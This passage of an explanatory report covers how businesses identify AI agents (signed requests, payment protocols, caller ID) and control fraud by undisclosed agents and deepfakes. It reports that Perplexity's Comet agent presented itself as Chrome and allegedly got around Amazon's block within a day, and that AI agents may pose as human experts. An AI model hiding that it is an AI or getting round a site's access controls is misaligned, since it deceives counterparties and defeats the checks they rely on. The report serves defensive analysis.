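The September 2026 draft is not final, but companies began using the method before the standard was finished. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests this way. A separate draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard format for operators to describe their agents.

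### Adding the user, the payment and the company

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Like Web Bot Auth, it relies on signed web requests, but Visa also decides which agents to approve. A merchant, or a company that handles the merchant's web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures that let the merchant recognize the consumer and take payment. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* explains that the agent also indicates whether its request is for product details or a purchase. A merchant could therefore let any approved agent browse, but ask it for more evidence before a purchase.

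Mastercard had announced a competing scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It registers agents and issues tokens that link a card to a particular agent and to what the cardholder has allowed, so the bank knows that software is making the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organizations, focuses on the user's permission. A user who is present for the purchase signs the exact contents of the shopping cart, while one who won't be there signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

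These schemes were designed mainly for shopping. A lender needs to know which company it is dealing with, and the closest tool for that is the verifiable legal-entity identifier. Companies in many financial markets already have a legal-entity identifier, a 20-character code that distinguishes them from firms with similar names. The verifiable version is a signed credential that lets a company prove that the code is its own and that a named person holds a particular role, such as finance director. Dunmore's finance director could then sign a credential for the agent, giving the lender an unbroken chain of credentials from the company to the agent.

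| Scheme | Agent or operator | User | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The web address that publishes the agent's keys | Not identified | Not covered |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved | The consumer, through a further signature | Whether the agent is browsing or buying, and payment details |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent | The cardholder, through the token | Limits attached to the token |
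| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The agent's part in the payment | Whoever signs the mandate | The exact purchase, or limits on it |
| Verifiable legal-entity identifier | None, unless the company adds a credential for its agent | The company and the person's role in it | Only what the role implies |

There is little evidence so far of how well any of these schemes works. In December 2025 Visa said that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, a tiny number for a network that handles hundreds of billions of payments a year. The first specifications of its protocol applied only to Visa's network. Few companies have a verifiable legal-entity identifier, so most lenders will still have to confirm an agent's authority by calling the borrower back. None of the schemes' sponsors appears to have published how much fraud its credentials prevented in 2026 or how many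 legitimate agents they turned away. A bank choosing between the schemes should ask for both figures, because a long list of partners mainly shows that a scheme is easy to join.

### Why a verified phone number doesn't mean a human caller

An agent that phones a treasurer can't attach a signed web request to its voice. The telephone network has its own system of signatures, STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC required large US phone companies to adopt by mid-2021 on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The caller's phone company adds a signed statement to the call, and the recipient's phone company checks it. The statement has one of three levels:

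- **A:** the company knows its customer and knows that the customer may use the number shown.
- **B:** it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number.
- **C:** it knows only where the call entered its network.

Regulators wanted to stop callers from displaying other people's numbers, so the system has no field for whether a person or a machine is speaking. A call that Gemini places from the user's own mobile number would normally qualify for level A, just as it would if the user were talking. Calls from a company that makes a million calls a day with a synthetic voice would normally qualify too, if it rents its numbers lawfully.

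The phone company can also vouch for the wrong number. The calls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary displayed the number of a former state party chair who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had given them level A attestation, and it later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case. Calls also lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment.

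An extension called Rich Call Data can add the caller's name and the reason for the call. It could also carry a notice that the caller is an AI, which screening software could read before anyone answered. Until phone companies support such a notice, a recipient who wants to verify a calling agent has to use another channel, such as the lender's published number.

### Proposals for identifying agents more fully

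A registry entry for an agent covers every copy of it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed identifying each instance, such as a single chat session. They compared this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 while records also exist for the whole model. With such an identifier, a counterparty could look up the agent's safety certificates, an investigator could find out who deployed it, and someone faced with a malfunctioning agent would know whom to contact to shut it down. They gave financial transactions and contact with real people as examples of where these identifiers seem most warranted.

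Instance identifiers would fill a gap in the trading records described earlier. If Anna's order in Lyon had carried one, the regulator could have asked the agent's operator for the instructions and news stories that led to the purchase. The drawback is less privacy, because the same records would describe what millions of people had asked their agents to do.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "Sign in with Google" buttons, to show that an agent has a user's authority to act. A website would receive proof of who the user is, a description of the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorizes that agent for a limited set of actions. The user could revoke the token without changing a password.

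It is hard to turn some instructions into rules that software can enforce. "Spend no more than $1,200" is easy to translate, but "Get us a fair rate on the loan" is harder because deciding what is fair requires judgment. South and colleagues suggested having a model translate ordinary language into precise permissions that a person can review. That seems workable for access to files and accounts, but in a negotiation, the company would probably do better to authorize the agent only to discuss terms and to accept them itself.

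Standards bodies have started to work on the same questions. NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and its cybersecurity center asked for comments on a project about identifying agents and controlling what they can access. The IETF's Web Bot Auth draft doesn't cover delegation. It lets a second party countersign a request, but Meunier and Major warn that the countersignature doesn't express consent or authority.

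### When only willing agents carry credentials

An owner who wants an agent to pass as human will not have it sign anything. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol is for honest clients that want to be recognized, and that an operator can abandon one address and set up another.

Credentials can still help against dishonest agents by taking honest ones out of the group that needs watching. Suppose a broker's software flags 1,000 automated logins, of which 900 come from customers' own agents and 100 from thieves with stolen passwords. If 800 of the customers' agents carry credentials, the broker can check those separately. Thieves then make up half of the remaining 200 logins, up from a tenth of the original 1,000, so the broker can reasonably refuse an uncredentialed agent or ask the account holder to confirm by phone.

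This argument holds only if most honest agents carry credentials and the broker can tell when a visitor without credentials is an agent. Until most honest agents carry them, a broker can infer very little from a missing one. Most people who log in with an ordinary browser also have no agent credential, so a broker that refused everyone without one would lose most of its customers. The rule is easier to apply on an API, where every visitor is a program.

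Cloudflare reports that its bot-detection software flagged all the undeclared crawling it observed from Perplexity. But Cloudflare sells that software, and crawlers that copy pages in bulk are probably easier to detect than an agent that buys one item from inside a customer's own browser. A shopping agent of this kind led to the best-known lawsuit on the subject.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while logged in as the user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and allow them only on the public parts of the site, as Cooley explains. Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome browser.

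*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter to Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of the dispute between the two companies. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop buying goods for its customers through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. In August 2025 Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser operating in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet got around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against unauthorized computer access.

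Amazon argued that it couldn't protect customers' data from a hijacked agent if it couldn't see which visitors were agents. It also complained that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option. For instance, Kaba writes that Comet didn't let customers add products to an existing delivery.

Perplexity publicly called Amazon's demand "a bully tactic" and accused Amazon of putting advertisements and upselling ahead of customers, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025). In court, it argued that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

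Comet's use of Chrome's name is not very damning. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers have copied each other's user-agent strings for years, because websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognize. Chrome's own string contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. But compatibility can't explain a new version that got around a block within a day, if that is what happened. Amazon's complaint about the shopping experience seems weak, since people who use Comet on Amazon have chosen that experience over Amazon's own.

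On March 9, 2026, the district court provisionally sided with Amazon, holding that a customer's permission wasn't enough when Amazon had refused permission. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect. The appeals court then overturned the order on August 4.

The August ruling depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary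 users criminals, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

Cooley notes that an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the website directly might be treated differently. The result therefore depends largely on where the agent's software runs, and does little to settle whether an agent may hide what it is. The judges also stated in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers. Suing customers would be unattractive, and it would oblige people to read the terms of every site they sent an agent to.

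On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift from hacking law to contract law. The case is back in the district court, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. The August decision concerned only a temporary ban, so no court has finally decided whether Perplexity did anything unlawful.

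Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse assistant the evening before, objecting that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can use passwords without seeing them.

A bank or broker that wants agents to identify themselves should require this in its customer contracts and, like Robinhood, give agents a separate means of access, rather than rely on computer-crime law.

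### Who decides which agents get in

Perplexity had a commercial reason to keep its agent anonymous, because Amazon would have excluded an agent that was honestly labeled. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not have permission to use the store, and Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon was developing similar shopping tools, Semafor reports, and it earns money from sponsored listings that an agent can ignore. Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) records Perplexity's argument that the ban was meant to stifle rivals.

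Amazon responds that a business may choose its partners. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a small restaurant but less convincing for a company so large that an agent barred from its store is much less useful to most shoppers. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would also discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

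A registry can concentrate this power further. A developer that Visa declines to approve could lose access to many merchants at once, including some that would have accepted its agent. Visa has a legitimate reason to screen agents, because someone has to remove those that commit fraud. Web Bot Auth needs no central approval, since anyone with a web address can publish keys. But many websites leave traffic filtering to a few companies such as Cloudflare, where one of the draft's two authors works, and those companies' default settings could determine which agents get through.

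Regulators could reduce the danger by setting separate rules for identification and admission. Every agent would have to disclose that it is an AI. A dominant platform could refuse an identified agent only for reasons it also applied to its own agents, such as a record of fraud or poor protection against hijacking. A registry would publish its criteria, give reasons for a rejection and hear appeals. Platforms would object that outsiders can't judge their security needs, and some disputes would be hard to settle. But blocking every agent that identifies itself also makes the problem worse for the platform, because a customer whose honest agent is blocked may give her password to one that pretends to be her.

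## Combining the checks and acting on the result

Detectors, identity checks and credentials all miss some undisclosed AI agents and wrongly reject some honest people. Anyone who relies on them needs a rule for combining their results and a way to limit the damage when all of them are wrong.

### Screening 1,000 applicants

Suppose an expert network receives 1,000 applications, 20 of them from AI agents posing as human experts. Every applicant answers a few questions by phone while a detector analyzes the voice. The detector flags 90% of the AI agents and 5% of the humans.

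Before rejecting anyone, the network gives flagged applicants a second check. On a video call, they have to read out a one-time code that they can get only through a former colleague the network chose. The network rejects applicants who fail this check, as 90% of machines and 2% of humans do.

Every number here is an assumption. The number of machines is the shakiest, because nobody knows how many apply to real networks.

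The detector flags 18 of the 20 machines (20 × 0.90) and 49 of the 980 humans (980 × 0.05), so only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are right. It wrongly flags just one human in 20, but there are so many more humans that these mistakes outnumber the machines it catches. A network that rejected everyone flagged would turn away 49 real experts to keep out 18 machines.

On average, the second check fails 16.2 of the 18 flagged machines and 0.98 of the 49 flagged humans, so the network rejects about 16 machines and one human. About four machines get through, two because the detector missed them and roughly two because they passed the second check.

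Now suppose the detector catches only 60% of the machines, close to the share of commercial synthetic voices that listeners caught in Müller and Choong's game.

| Average result | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Humans flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 20% |
| Machines rejected after the second check | 16.2 | 10.8 |
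| Humans rejected after the second check | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Machines accepted | 3.8 | 9.2 |

With the weaker detector, eight of the roughly nine machines that get in never undergo the second check, so even a perfect second check would not stop them.

The base rate, meaning the share of applicants that are machines, matters as much as the detector. If only two of the 1,000 applicants were machines, about 3% of the stronger detector's flags would be correct. If 100 were machines, 67% would be correct. A vendor therefore can't tell a buyer how often a flag will be correct without knowing the base rate among that buyer's applicants.

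A network can learn something about its own base rate by giving the second check to a random sample of applicants whom the detector did not flag, but one sample provides limited evidence. With the weaker detector, a sample of 100 would include at least one of the eight missed machines about 60% of the time. The stronger detector misses only two machines, so the chance falls to about 20%. A network that finds no machines in one month should keep sampling before it concludes that the detector missed none.

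### When both checks make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the second check fails 2% of the flagged humans, the same rate as for anyone else. That is reasonable for a code sent through a former colleague, which has nothing to do with how the applicant sounds. It would be a bad assumption for another voice detector, because someone who uses a communication aid or has a poor phone line might well fail both checks. If the second detector wrongly failed 40% of the humans whom the first had flagged, the network would reject about 20 real experts instead of one.

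To catch more machines, a network could give everyone both checks and reject anyone who fails either. A machine has a 40% chance of getting past the weaker detector and a 10% chance of passing the second check. If the checks make their mistakes independently, its chance of passing both is 4%, so on average fewer than one of the 20 machines would get in.

But every machine that passes the second check might also get past the detector, perhaps because its owner bought the best available software for both voice and video. Two machines would then get in, as many as with the second check alone, and the detector would add only false alarms. Rejecting anyone who fails either check would turn away about 68 humans, compared with about 20 for the second check alone, and would require 1,000 video calls instead of about 60.

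Two checks work best together when they would fail for different reasons. A better voice generator may defeat several voice tests at once, but it doesn't help its user receive a code meant for someone else.

### How much checking a decision deserves

A network can't meet every applicant in person, but a fund can meet one expert before a large investment. In the first version of the example, about one accepted expert in 260 is a machine. Suppose a meeting costs $300 and exposes every machine. If relying on an impostor would cost the fund $1 million, the expected loss without a meeting is about $3,900, so the meeting is worthwhile. If the loss would be $10,000, the expected loss is only about $39, and the meeting isn't worth its cost. The meeting breaks even at a loss of about $78,000, or about $32,000 if the network used the weaker detector.

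These calculations depend on guesses, so the exact thresholds aren't reliable, but they do give a reason to match the strictness of a check to the decision that follows. The same expert may need only a light check for a general conversation in March but a strict one in October, when a fund is about to act on the answers.

| Decision | Check beforehand | Limit on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how an industry works | Ask whether AI is taking part | Treat the answers as unconfirmed |
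| Taking a large position after an expert call | Confirm the career independently and meet in person | Stay below a set size until a second source agrees |
| Lending to a company whose agent negotiates by email | Confirm the agent's authority with the company | Pay out only after the finance director signs the final terms |
| Paying a new account for the first time | Call back on a known number | Require a second approver, a waiting period and a cap |

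### Controls that work when detection fails

The limits in the last column don't depend on anyone noticing a fake. If a second person must approve a payment, one deceived person can't send the money alone. A waiting period gives people time to call back and lets the urgency created by the caller wear off. A cap limits the loss if everything else fails.

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against three men over an alleged fraud in New York, accusing them of using technology to impersonate executives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the amount as $129 million in its title and "more than $100 million" in its opening paragraph. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. No court has decided whether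 the allegations are true.

ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes the alleged scheme, which prosecutors say ran from July 2024 to February 2026. Someone posing as the chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal, using AI on calls to mimic the executive's voice or image. The impostor referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm, whom the group also impersonated. The employee was then told to wire a large sum to an account the group controlled. *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, adds that the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments, and converted the proceeds to cryptocurrency.

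The alleged total is hard to assess from outside. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds up the six losses that the Justice Department itemizes and gets about $31.9 million, a quarter of that total. It also notes that the department did not name any AI tools, explain how the imitation worked or mention whether anyone had recovered money.

The most useful example is a payment that a bank's back office stopped. Brinsa, citing the indictment, writes that on October 8, 2024, an employee at a major New York investment bank received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, with a nondisclosure agreement attached. Prosecutors say the group deceived the employee into authorizing a wire and was seeking about $2.85 million. A month later, a Rhode Island bank allegedly lost about $2.68 million to the same method.

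Prosecutors did not explain why the back office stepped in, so nobody can credit a particular control. The office may have had a firm rule or just an alert clerk. But if the account is accurate, the money stayed in the bank because someone other than the deceived employee could stop it from leaving.

The defendants allegedly prepared for this kind of control. According to Brinsa, one of them kept a handwritten script for calls in which he posed as a lawyer. It included the line "answer is not yet" in case the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement. An employee who believed that would hesitate to consult a colleague. A company can prevent this by telling staff in advance that no confidentiality agreement suspends the approval rules and that the second approver can also be trusted with confidential information. The group also allegedly used the names of real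 lawyers at real firms, so an employee who searched for the name would have found a real person and might have felt reassured.

Payment controls also protect against frauds that involve no synthetic voice. A defendant pleaded guilty in a separate case of business email compromise, in which criminals use email to pose as someone the victim trusts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the victims followed fraudulent instructions and wired money to accounts that he and his accomplices controlled. A second approver might stop such a payment, which a voice detector would miss.

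### What went wrong at Arup

The engineering firm Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it had lost money to a fraud. That January, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but stopped doubting after a video meeting in which the other participants, all fake, looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with the head office.

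Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance. The figures in it mainly gave orders and hardly conversed with the employee, so an unexpected question might have exposed them. But such questions are a weak defense now that software can answer them live.

The number of transfers shows why the cap has to cover the total that an employee can send to all new accounts within, say, a week. A limit on each payment would only have led the criminals to ask for more payments, and a limit on each account could have led them to use more accounts. With a combined cap of $500,000 a week, the employee could have lost at most that much in the first week, and the company would have had several days to notice.

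### Why a second approver can fail too

Approvers can all make the same mistake, just as detectors can. In 2014, someone posing as the president of the software company Medidata emailed an accounts payable employee about a confidential acquisition, and a supposed lawyer then phoned her. She needed approval from two executives, who had also received an email that appeared to come from the president. Both approved a transfer of about $4.8 million. When the criminals asked for another payment, one of the executives noticed a suspicious reply address. The employee then wrote to the real president, who had not requested either payment.

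Medidata had three people looking at one forged source. The second approver should instead make an independent call-back to the executive.

A call-back can go wrong in the same way. In 2013, a caller claiming to represent a supplier asked the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for the request on letterhead, and a letter arrived by email. An employee verified it by phoning the number printed on the letter. Apache sent about $7 million to the wrong account but recovered much of the money.

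These controls also slow down honest business. A real acquisition may have a deadline, and chief executives sometimes resent waiting for a clerk. Companies usually respond by allowing exceptions for senior people, which is dangerous when criminals impersonate them. An exception should need the agreement of someone in another department, and the company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for holding a payment, even if the caller turns out to be genuine.

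### After someone suspects an undisclosed agent

Someone who suspects that a counterparty is an undisclosed AI agent can take these steps:

1. Pause whatever depends on the conversation, such as a payment, a trade or a new employee's access to company systems. "I need to check something and will come back to you" accuses nobody.
2. Confirm through a second channel. Ask the person or company that the counterparty claims to represent whether the request is theirs and whether an AI agent is acting for them.
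3. Keep the recordings, transcripts, original emails, phone numbers and account details. Many systems delete these automatically, so somebody has to turn that off.
4. Trace the principal. An impostor who sells expert calls has to be paid somewhere, and the name on that account may be the best lead. The phone company or the agent's vendor may know who its customer is, but may require a court order before it tells anyone.
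5. Work out what money, information and decisions the exchange affected, including earlier conversations with the same counterparty.
6. Report the incident where the law or a contract requires it.
7. Hear the person or company under suspicion before making any rejection final.

A victim who has already sent money should first phone the bank and ask it to recall the payment, because criminals move the funds on quickly. In the United States, the victim should also report the fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center's recovery team secured holds on about two-thirds of the $848 million involved in the cases it pursued in 2024. Those cases had a reasonable chance of success, so the average victim does worse.

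Tracing the principal may reveal a legitimate company that didn't disclose its AI agent. The lender can then ask the company to confirm the terms, or consider whether the deception makes the contract voidable. A thief would call for a different response, so there is good reason not to treat every undisclosed agent as a crime.

After a call with a fake expert, a fund should assume that its questions have leaked. It should discard the answers, look for other research that relied on them, and ask the network whether the same "expert" spoke to other clients. If the answers contained what looked like a company's confidential figures, the fund should get legal advice before it trades, because a machine can pass on stolen information as easily as a person.

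### What has to be reported, and to whom

No general law requires a company to report that a caller turned out to be software. If a disclosure duty applied, the company may complain to whichever authority enforces it. Whether the company must report the incident usually depends on what else happened.

US banks and brokers must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, generally when at least $5,000 is involved and within 30 days of detecting them. In a 2024 alert, FinCEN asked them to include a specific phrase in reports about deepfakes so that it could find those cases. Under EU and UK data protection law, a company that has exposed personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. It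 is debatable whether a deceptive phone call that did not involve the company's computers counts as a cybersecurity incident.

An expert network's contracts may require it to tell clients about an impostor. Even if they don't, the network should tell every fund that spoke to the impostor, since only those funds know which of their decisions relied on its answers.

### Hearing the person who may have been wrongly accused

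In the worked example, the network rejects one real expert for every 16 machines. That person may have lost touch with old colleagues or missed the code because of an outdated address. The network can't tell which of the 17 is the real expert, so it has to give all of them a way to object.

A fair process gives the applicant the reason for the rejection and a different way to prove who they are, because repeating the failed check would probably repeat any mistake. Someone who was not involved in the first decision should review the case by a fixed date. If the rejection was wrong, the network should correct its records and tell anyone it shared the suspicion with. Telling other networks that a real person is fake could lead to a defamation claim.

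Explaining the reason helps some impostors do better next time. The network can reduce this risk by telling the applicant that it couldn't confirm their career, without revealing the detector's score or threshold.

The law sometimes requires part of this process. In the EU, people generally have a right to human review when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. US lenders must normally give refused applicants the reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. However, a bank that has filed a suspicious activity report may not tell the person concerned. The bank can and should still give an honest customer a chance to respond, for example by asking for another document or offering an appointment at a branch.

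### Who bears the loss

A company that sends money to a criminal usually has a claim against the criminal, but the claim is worth little if nobody can find the criminal or the money. In practice, the company's recovery then depends on whether a bank, a business partner or an insurer will share the loss.

Under the US rules on wire transfers between businesses and banks, liability for a fraudulent payment depends largely on who gave the order. If a thief used stolen credentials to send the payment, the bank generally bears the loss unless it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. If a fraudulent call persuaded an employee with authority to send it, the order was the company's own, so the company normally bears the loss. Deepfake frauds like the one against Arup belong in the second group, so the company's internal controls matter more than the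 bank's.

Banks can still be drawn into a dispute. Clarkston, in *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks*, advises them to document commercially reasonable security procedures, follow them consistently and deal with discrepancies between the recipient's name and the account number. In the United States, the receiving bank may generally rely on the number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number refer to different people. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the two before a transfer and warn the payer about a mismatch. This check would catch a criminal who gives a real supplier's name with a different account number, but not one who opened an account in a similar name.

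The United Kingdom gives smaller victims more protection. Since October 2024, banks have normally had to refund up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick consumers, very small businesses or small charities into making a domestic payment. A firm of Arup's size does not qualify. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

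If the criminal posed as a supplier, the company may still owe the real supplier for the goods. Some US courts instead place the loss on whichever business was better able to prevent the fraud, such as a supplier that ignored signs of a break-in to its email. For an expert call, the fund may get back only its fee unless its contract with the expert network provides for more.

Insurance coverage is less certain than many companies assume. *Deepfake deception* (2026), by the law firm Kennedys, explains that cyber policies often require a network security failure that led to unauthorized access or stolen data. If a cloned voice persuades an authorized employee to make a payment, no network has been breached, so an insurer may argue that the policy doesn't apply. Even a policy that covers phishing may define it as requiring a compromised email account. Crime insurance may be a better fit, but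 it often has a much lower limit for payments that an employee made willingly.

The frauds at Medidata and Apache led to lawsuits over crime policies that covered computer fraud. Medidata won in 2018 because the criminals had manipulated its email system so that their messages appeared to come from the president. Apache lost in 2016 because the court considered the email only an incidental part of the fraud. Both cases predate convincing voice clones. A claim over a deepfake on an ordinary phone call looks more like Apache's, or even weaker, since there may be no email at all. A company should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment that an employee authorizes after a call from a synthetic voice.

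A company should read the conditions of its insurance policy, because some policies pay only if the employee first verified the request by an independent method. Skipping a call-back can therefore leave the company without insurance cover for the lost payment. Kennedys expects underwriters to look increasingly at executive identity checks, multiple approvals for large transactions and staff training, and advises companies to document these controls before anything goes wrong.
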